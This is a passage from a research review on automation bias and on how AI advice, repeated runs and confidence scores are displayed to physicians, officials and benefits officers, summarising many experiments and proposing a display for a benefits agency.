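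Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

These averages probably understate the harm in the altered cases. If the physicians shown errors did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they averaged about 62% on the three altered ones. Consulting the AI was also optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical research digest. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, a question for the later section on training.

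Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the trial may not isolate a bias towards machines. All the recommendations came from ChatGPT, and no comparison group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, supports the objection. Physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnoses worsened to a similar extent under both labels.

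Whether the Lahore physicians showed automation bias depends partly on the definition. Under the definition used here, people show it when they give automated advice too much weight, even if they trust it no more than a colleague's. The physicians may have done that if the case notes contained enough evidence to reveal the errors in the advice. A stricter definition requires people to defer more to machines than to colleagues, and the trial cannot show whether the physicians did.

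The right remedy may depend on why people follow wrong advice from an AI system, even though the patient is harmed either way. If they overrate machines, teaching them how AI systems fail should help. If they follow any confident adviser whose claims they cannot easily check, they need better access to the evidence, and hospitals should also worry about wrong advice from senior colleagues.

### Comparing visible advice with hidden advice

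*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI advice. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to all 260 consultations and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140. In the other 120 the doctors did not see them, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the same diagnosis as the assistant on their own.

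When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and 40.4% if they couldn't. As with the tutors described earlier, the doctors would therefore have made many of these mistakes anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but it might be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −3 to 37.

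The published counts also make it possible to work out the corresponding figures for right suggestions.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctors matched it when visible | Doctors matched it when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 17.6 points |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 16.5 points |

Seeing a suggestion seems to have moved doctors towards it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so there is little sign that they could tell which suggestions to follow. However, the samples are small, and these differences are not adjusted for the doctor or the case.

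The assistant still helped overall because it was right more often than wrong. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of consultations in which at least one was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. Consultations took about 11% longer. The doctors in the comparison group had no other reference tools, which may have made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a normal surgery. At least one of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

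The assistant helped mainly with difficult cases. It raised accuracy by an estimated 44 points in the quarter of cases that unaided doctors found hardest, but lowered it by about 8 points in the easiest quarter. This pattern is partly a statistical artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well the unaided doctors did on them in the same study. A case that those doctors missed by bad luck would count as hard, and the assistant would then appear to help with it. An agency should still include easy cases in its test, because people already get most of them right and advice has more room to lower accuracy than to raise it.

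### Good advice that physicians did not use

The same table shows under-reliance. In 16 of the 89 consultations where the screen showed a correct suggestion, doctors ranked a different diagnosis first. Some may have listed the correct diagnosis second or third, so they did not necessarily dismiss it.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap in a trial with 50 American physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Experts who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers.

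The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so access to the tool made little or no difference to their scores. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, its median score was 92%.

Some of the physicians probably ignored good advice, but the trial did not measure this, and there are other explanations for their lower scores. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and entered the whole case, whereas the physicians wrote their own questions, and nine of the 25 with access had used such a model at most once before. They may never have seen the answers for which GPT-4 scored 92%. The scoring also gave no points for missing answers, which may have favoured a model that fills in every box over a physician with an hour for six cases.

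An agency can distinguish these possibilities by saving the conversations, as Goh and colleagues did. If the system gave the right answer and the officer rejected it, the officer relied on the system too little. If the system never gave the right answer, the officer may need a standard prompt or help with asking questions. Telling that officer to trust the system more would be a mistake, because its answers may have been poor.

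### Civil servants and police officers

Research on officials has paid more attention to whether people treat a machine differently from a human adviser. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran experiments in the Netherlands in which participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this stricter sense.

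They did find another problem, which they call selective adherence. Their second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, also found no extra deference to the algorithm and, this time, no selective adherence either. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. If so, the result may not hold at other times or in other countries.

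These findings are compatible with the medical ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how people responded to the same advice from two sources, while the radiology experiments compared responses to right and wrong advice. Officials could follow wrong predictions far too often and still show no preference for machines, so the Dutch results are not evidence that a benefits agency's officers will catch errors.

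Police officers also followed advice selectively. In an experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch officers using a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement. Explanations did not increase their trust. Officers who behave this way will override some of the system's errors, but they will also reject correct advice when their first impression is wrong.

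An overall acceptance rate can hide such selective behaviour. To look for it, an agency can prepare two copies of a file that differ only in the claimant's name, each with the same wrong recommendation to refuse. If officers accept the refusal more often for one name, they are relying on the system in a discriminatory way. However, there is little evidence on officials, and neither of these Dutch projects used a language model.

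### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Military operators can have only seconds to decide whether to accept a system's output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, mention two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification software, along with an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, contributed to three deaths. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine air defence incidents in the US Army and Navy alongside accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and airliners. They argue that organisations share responsibility with the operator because they can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures.

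Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person practised on five images of aircraft and then had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was wrong about half the time. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

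People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When a question has two possible answers, advice that is right half the time will match a person's first answer in about half the rounds. So if nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser supported, people switched in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

People switched their answers most often on the advice of a human analyst when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often on the advice of the algorithm when the adviser was described as still in training. The description of the algorithm's testing made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, so announcing that a system has passed rigorous tests may mainly influence agency staff who already trust AI.

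Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge and experience of AI with an index that combined quiz questions, familiarity and practical experience. In their main result, the predicted chance of switching after a recommendation from the algorithm was 20% for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as aversion among beginners, overconfidence in AI among people who know a little, and more balanced reliance among those who know a lot.

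The switching rates alone do not establish that interpretation, because people with the most AI background switched even less than beginners and so could equally be the most averse. The direction of the switches is more informative. Among those who had done poorly in practice, about 50% of switches by people with little AI background corrected an error, which is no better than chance because the advice was right half the time. In the same group, the figure was nearly 70% for people with a lot of AI background. That suggests discernment, although few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

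People may also have had little evidence of their own to weigh against the advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than chance, and the later images were harder. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well trained. Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are a fair substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but trained operators should have more evidence of their own. Some of the switching after advice may also have been second thoughts, and the rounds without advice are little help in estimating how much, because people could not revise their answers in them.

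### Newer models and advice that varies

Most of the medical evidence concerns older language models. The trials described above used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which make more mistakes than current models. The Lahore team has since run another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested whether accuracy figures and colour-coded confidence signals make physicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Its 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases. The trial used ChatGPT-5.1, according to a copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah. In the small experiment with ChatGPT-5 described earlier, people who saw only the model's answers missed most of the wrong ones, so a newer model does not by itself make users better at catching errors.

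A more accurate model changes which mistakes are most common. The Madrid assistant's leading suggestion was right in 62% of consultations. If doctors treat its suggestions as they did in the study, then in every 100 consultations they will match about 21 wrong suggestions and fail to put 11 right ones first. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and doctors treated its suggestions the same way, they would match about 6 wrong suggestions and fail to put 16 right ones first. Under-reliance would then be more common, although following one wrong suggestion could still do more harm than missing several right ones. Doctors might also become less careful as errors became rarer, a problem discussed in the section on daily use.

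Only two of these experiments clearly allowed different people to get different advice on the same case. Goh and colleagues gave physicians live access to GPT-4, and Cusacovich and colleagues used an assistant that responded to each conversation as it unfolded. Dratsch and colleagues, Qazi and colleagues, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, Horowitz and Kahn, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc controlled what the advice said. Their results show how people respond to a single wrong answer, but not what they would do if they could ask again and get a different one.

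Neither experiment with live advice measured how much of the variation was due to chance. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 on its own three times but reported one median for all the runs. In the Madrid experiment, the assistant's suggestions also depended on what the doctor had asked the patient, so two doctors could get different advice on the same case for good reason.

An analyst could still use the Madrid data to compare doctors' responses on cases where the assistant was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as proposed earlier for different runs of one claim. The researchers have published the full dataset, in which 260 consultations drew on only 40 cases, an average of 6.5 per case. An agency that tests its officers with a live system can make the same comparison if it saves the exact answer each officer saw.

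## Showing several answers to the same question

The agency's software could ask a question five times instead of once. It could then show the officer one answer, two or three in full, many with their similarities marked, or only a summary such as "4 of 5 answers were yes". An officer who sees two full answers can compare their reasons but can't tell how common each answer is, while a count provides that information without any reasons to check.

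The direct evidence comes mostly from online volunteers and students. The largest experiment also used separate AI models, which only partly substitute for repeated runs of one model.

### One, two or three answers in full

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 online volunteers in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, a fact few people know. Each volunteer gave a first answer, read one to three passages from an AI assistant, answered three comprehension questions and rated the assistant's capability from 1 to 7. The researchers took the passages from ChatGPT and edited them so that some gave the right answer (the United Kingdom) and others a wrong one (Germany). The study covered every possible sequence of right and wrong passages.

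People whose passages conflicted rated the assistant's capability about 0.16 standard deviations lower than people whose passages agreed, after adjustment for other factors. The two groups' comprehension scores were about the same on average. Conflict seemed to improve comprehension, by about 0.13 standard deviations, only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were right. This gain held for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Scores also depended on which passages people happened to get, since someone who carefully read a passage that wrongly gave Germany as the answer would get the main question wrong.

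When two passages conflict, there is no majority, so the reader has to look at the reasons. With three, many volunteers simply went with the answer that appeared most often. One wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages." Three passages are also more work to read, and Lee and colleagues suspect that some volunteers skimmed them.

The results on switching are easier to interpret. The rows for unanimous passages combine people who read one, two or three passages.

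| First answer | What the passages gave | People who switched to the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Right | Two wrong, one right | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Wrong | All right | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Wrong | Two right, one wrong | 27 of 38 (71%) |

One dissenting passage made people less likely to follow the majority, but by almost the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. People hesitated but could not settle which answer was right, because the rules forbade them to search for information. The same hesitation could be useful to a benefits officer, who can check the claimant's file. However, the numbers are small and all come from one question. Some volunteers may also have reported what the passages said without believing it, since this was a comprehension test.

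Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a system is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. Their results do not clearly support that threshold, because the benefit of a second answer grew with the system's accuracy in their simulations. Average accuracy is also of little use for judging whether the answer on a borderline claim is right. Disagreement between runs on the officer's current file is a better reason to show a second answer.

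### Ten answers and what people read into them

Swoopes and colleagues showed ten answers at once to 19 participants, nearly all of them students and many in computer science. Each participant considered one question using three displays: a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with sentences of similar structure and meaning in the same colour. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about trust, workload and how human the system seemed. The display had no significant effect on any of these.

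A study this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The workload result is hard to interpret because the researchers suspect that participants did not read the ten answers thoroughly enough to notice the extra effort. The questionnaires also measured attitudes rather than reliance.

In interviews, one participant who got the same main answer ten times trusted the model because they thought it might be drawing on a reliable source. Another said they would not even check Google after such repetition. When the answers differed, one person concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But someone who had read varied answers about the inventor of the lightbulb took the variety as a sign of wide knowledge, whether or not all the facts were true.

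A participant who had asked for advice on work-life balance trusted several answers more than a single answer because they could always find something they approved of. This would be a problem in a benefits office, where an officer who already wanted to refuse a claim could look through ten answers, find the one that recommended refusal and copy its reasons into the letter.

Most people will not compare ten answers. In *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024), five users of language models, including a journalist and two language-processing researchers, tried to check facts by running the same prompt repeatedly, generating up to five answers per question. One said they could not compare more than three answers and, if given ten, would pick three at random. The same person tended to trust the model if the first three answers agreed, but knew that three might not be enough.

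Ten full answers take too long to read for routine work. At 240 words a minute, ten answers of 150 words each take just over six minutes, so an officer with forty files would spend more than four hours reading.

### Panels of three and five AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing website. Each person judged 50 cases of one type: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers in turn, and gave a final answer. Every adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

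Three advisers helped a little on the income and dating tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

These averages don't show how strongly people responded to agreement among the advisers. The table gives relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer against wrong advice) for panels of three advisers. Where the advisers disagreed, "advice" means the majority's answer.

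| Task | Switched to right advice, all three agreed | Switched to right advice, two agreed | Kept a right answer, all three agreed | Kept a right answer, two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Participants were more likely to follow a panel's advice when the panel was unanimous, whether the advice was right or wrong. This was often sensible, because unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants. But when a unanimous panel was wrong about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only about a fifth of the time.

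In panels of five advisers, a single dissenter weakened the majority's influence on two of the three tasks. On the dating task, people who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 65% of the time when all five advisers agreed, 42% when four did and 28% when three did. But resisting the majority did not necessarily improve decisions. On the reoffending task, people who initially disagreed with the panel gave the correct final answer 67% of the time when it was unanimous and 37% when one adviser dissented.

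With a 3–2 split, the advice did not improve accuracy on any task, and people's confidence fell on two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. A panel that splits 3–2 offers little guidance, so some loss of confidence is reasonable, but these participants had nothing else to consult.

The last 88 participants saw panels of three advisers with faces, names and a conversational style. These features changed neither accuracy nor reliance, so an agency has little reason to present runs as a team of colleagues. Doing so might also make the runs look more independent than they are.

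The order in which agreement appears may also matter. *Multi-Agent Consensus* compared groups of AI agents that formed a majority, included a dissenting minority or gradually came to agree.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that on factual tasks, the majority changed people's opinions fastest, while a dissenter often delayed the change. Gradual agreement could raise people's confidence even though the underlying information stayed the same. Showing matching runs one by one might have a similar effect, so it is safer to show all the results together.

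### Why five runs are not five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were separate decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Each tree learned from a different random sample of data and features, so the trees could make different mistakes. Five runs of one language model, by contrast, share the same training, including its gaps.

Agreement between answers is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three advisers each answer yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time and make their errors independently. All three will be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%, so when they agree, they will be right about 93% of the time. Now suppose an AI system is also right in 70% of cases but always gives the same answer to the same case. Three runs will always agree, and their shared answer will be right only 70%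 of the time. Real advisers and real runs fall somewhere between these extremes.

Trees and runs also disagree for different reasons. A tree that disagrees has learned something different from the others, whereas a run that disagrees may be a chance error on a case that the system nearly always gets right. The panel experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to agreement than of how much they should trust it.

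People do not seem to make this distinction on their own. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an AI system based its advice on different kinds of input, which sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. The advice was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement did not predict accuracy, but participants still followed the advice more when the inputs agreed. The paper also cites research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after being told to count only independent support. A line of text explaining that runs are not independent may therefore have little effect.

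### Tools that mark or summarise the differences

Software can do some of the comparing. RELIC, a tool built by Cheng and colleagues, displays one main answer and checks it against other runs. It splits the answer into single claims, such as "Rodrigo is Spanish", and turns each claim into a question. It then looks for the answer to that question in every other run and groups the answers that mean the same thing. A small bar above the key words shows runs that support the claim in blue, runs that contradict it in orange and runs that do not mention it as empty space. Clicking the bar shows the alternative answers and the sentences they came from.

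Ten people used the tool to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the plastic pink flamingo. They all considered it important how many runs supported a claim, but they disagreed about claims that most runs neither included nor contradicted. Some deleted these claims, and others kept them if they were minor details. Two participants noticed that the runs named different Massachusetts towns as his birthplace, so they kept only the state.

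Another participant enjoyed watching the orange bars turn blue after an edit. But blue means only that the runs agree, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a text can still be wrong when every bar is blue. Their study had no comparison display, so it cannot show whether the tool led to better corrections.

Marking every difference between answers would not help much. When Lee and colleagues examined 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers, the most common difference was paraphrase, where only the wording changed. Other pairs had different main answers, or the same main answer with different or fuller details. An officer's display should mark differences in the decision first, then differences in the reasons, and ignore differences in wording.

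GROVE, a tool by Reif and colleagues, draws many answers as paths through a diagram. The paths merge where answers share words or meaning and branch where they differ. In three experiments with 47, 44 and 40 online participants, the researchers compared this diagram with a plain list, using short descriptions of invented monsters and places. People were about 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram when judging which of two sets of answers was more varied. With the list, they were about 6 points more accurate on questions about the content of one set, and 10 points more accurate at identifying specific differences between two sets.

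The diagram also became unreadable when answers were long and differed throughout. It could help an analyst who wants an overview of a repeated-run test, but an officer needs the details of one claim, and the list worked better for those. Most participants liked the idea of combining the diagram and the list.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for a summary. The study involved 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI to describe images. Such users cannot easily check a description against the image, and some compare the output of several apps instead. Each image had nine descriptions, three from each of three models. Participants looked for unreliable claims in a single description, in a list of all nine, or in a combined version with a summary. The summary sorted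 the content into agreements, disagreements and points that only one model mentioned.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined version and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

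People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the summary as with one description. They also raised more false alarms, but these made up a smaller share of their flags. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant remarks, 22% of flags were mistaken with one description, 20% with the list and 13% with the summary.

These results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use, because the researchers chose ambiguous images and asked people to look for problems. When participants had several descriptions, they relied on disagreement between them for 209 of the 219 claims they flagged. One person flagged a correct detail about Romania because only some of the descriptions mentioned it. Participants would have had no such cue for an error that all nine descriptions shared, and one said she felt "pretty secure" about the points on which the models agreed.

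Eleven of the 15 liked the summary best. To show the level of support, five of the 15 preferred counts for each model, four preferred percentages, and two preferred words such as "moderately supported", which others found ambiguous. Four wanted no indicator. A language model wrote the summaries and could have added errors of its own. An agency can avoid this risk for the main result by making each run record its decision in a fixed field, so that ordinary software can count the decisions.

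### A display for the benefits officer

None of these studies tested the display proposed here, so an agency should treat it as a starting point. The software runs the question five times. Each run must produce an answer of "yes", "no" or "more facts needed", along with its main reason and the page of the file that supports it. The display the officer sees then depends on how the runs compare.

| Result of the five runs | What the officer sees |
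|---|---|
| Same decision, same reason | One answer in full, the count, and a warning about shared errors |
| Same decision, different reasons | The count for each reason, such as "5 of 5 refuse: 3 for resignation, 2 for a missed deadline", with the pages cited and the same warning |
| Four runs against one | One answer from each side in full, the counts, and the point on which they differ |
| Any other split | No recommendation, only the point in dispute and the relevant pages, with the answers available on request |

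The officer never has to read more than two full answers, which fits the results of Lee and colleagues and the RELIC interviews. The software picks an answer from each side at random, so that the most polished text does not get an advantage. It also randomises which answer comes first, because volunteers in the Nobel experiment did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong. Both answers should be about the same length, since readers tend to trust longer ones.

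When four runs give one answer and a fifth gives another, the display needs to show the counts, because two answers side by side would otherwise look equally common. But people who see the counts are tempted to take the majority answer without reading the reasons. An agency could test whether officers read more carefully if the counts appear below the two answers.

When the runs split more evenly, the point on which they differ is the most useful information. If three runs assume that the claimant resigned and two assume a dismissal, the officer needs to find out which happened. A recommendation based on three runs out of five would distract from that. The software should also save all five runs and any further ones the officer requests, so that a supervisor can see whether the officer kept asking until the system gave the desired answer.

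The display is most likely to do harm when all five runs agree. With five runs per case, the invented system in the earlier 100-case calculation would be wrong on about one unanimous answer in nine. The officer's screen could therefore show a message like this, with the agency's own figure: "The answer was no in all 5 runs. The runs come from the same system and can repeat the same mistake. In our last test, 1 in 9 unanimous answers was wrong." The screen should not show a green tick or words such as "confirmed", which suggest that somebody has checked the answer.

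Officers may soon stop noticing a message that appears on most files, so the agency should add specific warnings where it can. For example, if its test showed that the system still applies an old filing deadline, any claim that depends on the deadline could carry the note "This system has used the old deadline in past tests. Check the date against the current rule." The agency could also add runs from another supplier's model, which may not share the error. It should report these separately, as "5 of 5 from system A, 0 of 2 from system B", because officers couldn't see from "5 of 7" that the two systems disagreed.

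Before adopting the display, the agency should compare it with the ordinary one-answer screen on closed claims, including some that all five runs get wrong. Suppose officers accept 60% of wrong answers on the ordinary screen. The new display might lower this to 40% when the runs disagree but raise it to 80% when they are unanimous. If half of the system's errors are unanimous, officers will still accept 60% of wrong answers overall, the same as on the ordinary screen. If a later model makes fewer errors on which its runs disagree, so that 70% of its remaining errors are unanimous, officers will accept 68% of them, and the ordinary screen would be safer.

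## Showing how sure the system is

An uncertainty display shows the user how sure the system is of an answer, through a number, a phrase, a colour or a mark. The benefits officer might see "Yes, 80% sure" or "I'm not sure, but it seems the claimant qualifies". This takes up less screen space than several full answers. It helps only if answers shown as less certain are wrong more often and officers respond by checking them. In experiments so far, neither condition holds reliably.

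### Where the number comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts methods for estimating how sure a model is into three groups. They use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the model's own statement of how sure it is, or the agreement between its answers across runs, so "80% sure" means something different in each group.

The software computes word probabilities as it generates an answer, so using them takes almost no extra computation. However, they measure how likely the wording is, which is only loosely connected to whether the answer is true. If a model could equally well write "eligible" or "entitled", each word may have a probability near 50% even though the verdict is the same either way. The probabilities also depend on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*) took answers from five small open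 models and computed the probability of those same answers after different instructions. The average was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Many agencies cannot use this method because suppliers of commercial models often restrict access to the probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

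A designer can instead ask the model to add a confidence figure from 0 to 100. This works with any model and needs only one run, but the figure is generated text like the rest of the answer. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers and asked models only for their confidence, the models gave almost the same figure to correct answers and plausible wrong ones. The wording of the request also has a large effect, and according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), no way of asking works best everywhere.

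Measuring agreement between runs requires running the system several times per case, and it misses errors that the system makes consistently. Ding compared it with the other two methods on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for a score based on word probabilities. Stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to keep. With only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

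An office that has stored repeated runs can use them to detect overconfidence without knowing the right answers. Suppose five runs on a file give three "yes" answers and two "no" answers, each with a stated confidence of 95%. At most three of the five can be right, so 95% is too high. Across a set of cases, the system is overconfident if its average stated confidence is higher than the average share of runs that give the most common answer. A system can pass this check and still be badly overconfident, since it may give the same wrong answer every time.

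### Checking whether 80% means 80%

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers marked "80% sure" are correct. An agency can check this by grouping answers by score and comparing each group's average score with its accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked AI agents 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and required a confidence score with every answer. The table shows most of the results for two of the models when their folders contained only the relevant documents.

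| Model | Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 80–89% | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| Fable 5 | 90–100% | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90–100% | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |

Fable 5's confidence scores of 90% or more were accurate. Its scores in the eighties look too high, but only 20 answers had such scores, so the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a score of at least 90%. Its scores implied about two errors in 123 answers, but there were 21. The real gap is probably smaller, because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong when they used a different format for a date or an amount.

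Researchers often summarise such a table as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

With the six answers that the table leaves out, Fable 5's error is about 4.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6-sol's is 15.6.

A score can have a low calibration error and still not help an officer decide which answers to check. If GPT-5.6-sol had marked every answer "83% sure", its error would have been almost zero, but right and wrong answers would have had the same score. In Lee and See's terms, the score would have had good calibration and no resolution. An agency should therefore also check whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

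The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average of (p − y)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that gives ten answers at 95% confidence and gets seven right scores 0.27, while the same answers at 70% confidence would score 0.21. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used this measure to test 15 models on 200 four-option questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Five scored worse than a model would by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest.

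Calibration also varies between models and may vary between tasks. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a test in which models had to identify who wrote a text. The Claude models, including the newer Fable 5.2, were underconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. An agency therefore can't assume that a supplier's calibration figures hold for its own claims.

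The agency can correct the scores, though. If, in its own test, 70% of the answers scored at 90–100% were right, the officer's screen should show 70% for answers in that band. To know that figure to within about ten points, the agency needs at least 80 answers in the band, from different cases. It has to repeat the test for every new version of the model.

Warning people that an AI's confidence scores are unreliable is a poor substitute for correcting the scores. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants got help recognising whether an AI's confidence was accurate. They trusted an overconfident AI less than participants without this help did, which seems right. But they also trusted an underconfident AI less, although its answers were better than its scores suggested, so the help could make under-reliance on such a system worse.

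### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

Many systems express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two ways of doing so with 404 American crowdworkers. Each person answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use the internet. Most also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In two groups, a random half of these answers included a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

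| What people saw | People | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges lowered agreement by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had roughly half the effect, and that smaller effect could be due to chance. However, the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, so the case for "I'm not sure" over "It's not clear" is weaker than it looks in the table. People without any AI did best, mainly because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

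First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones). They may have made people warier of all the system's answers, hedged or not. In the first-person group, agreement was 79.5% for unhedged answers and 73.4% for hedged ones, a difference that was not significant. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9%. If a system's hedges tracked its errors, an agency would want people to react to individual hedges, as the impersonal group did.

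Hedging a right answer does harm. The table below, from an exploratory analysis of the same experiment, shows how often people ended up with the right answer.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

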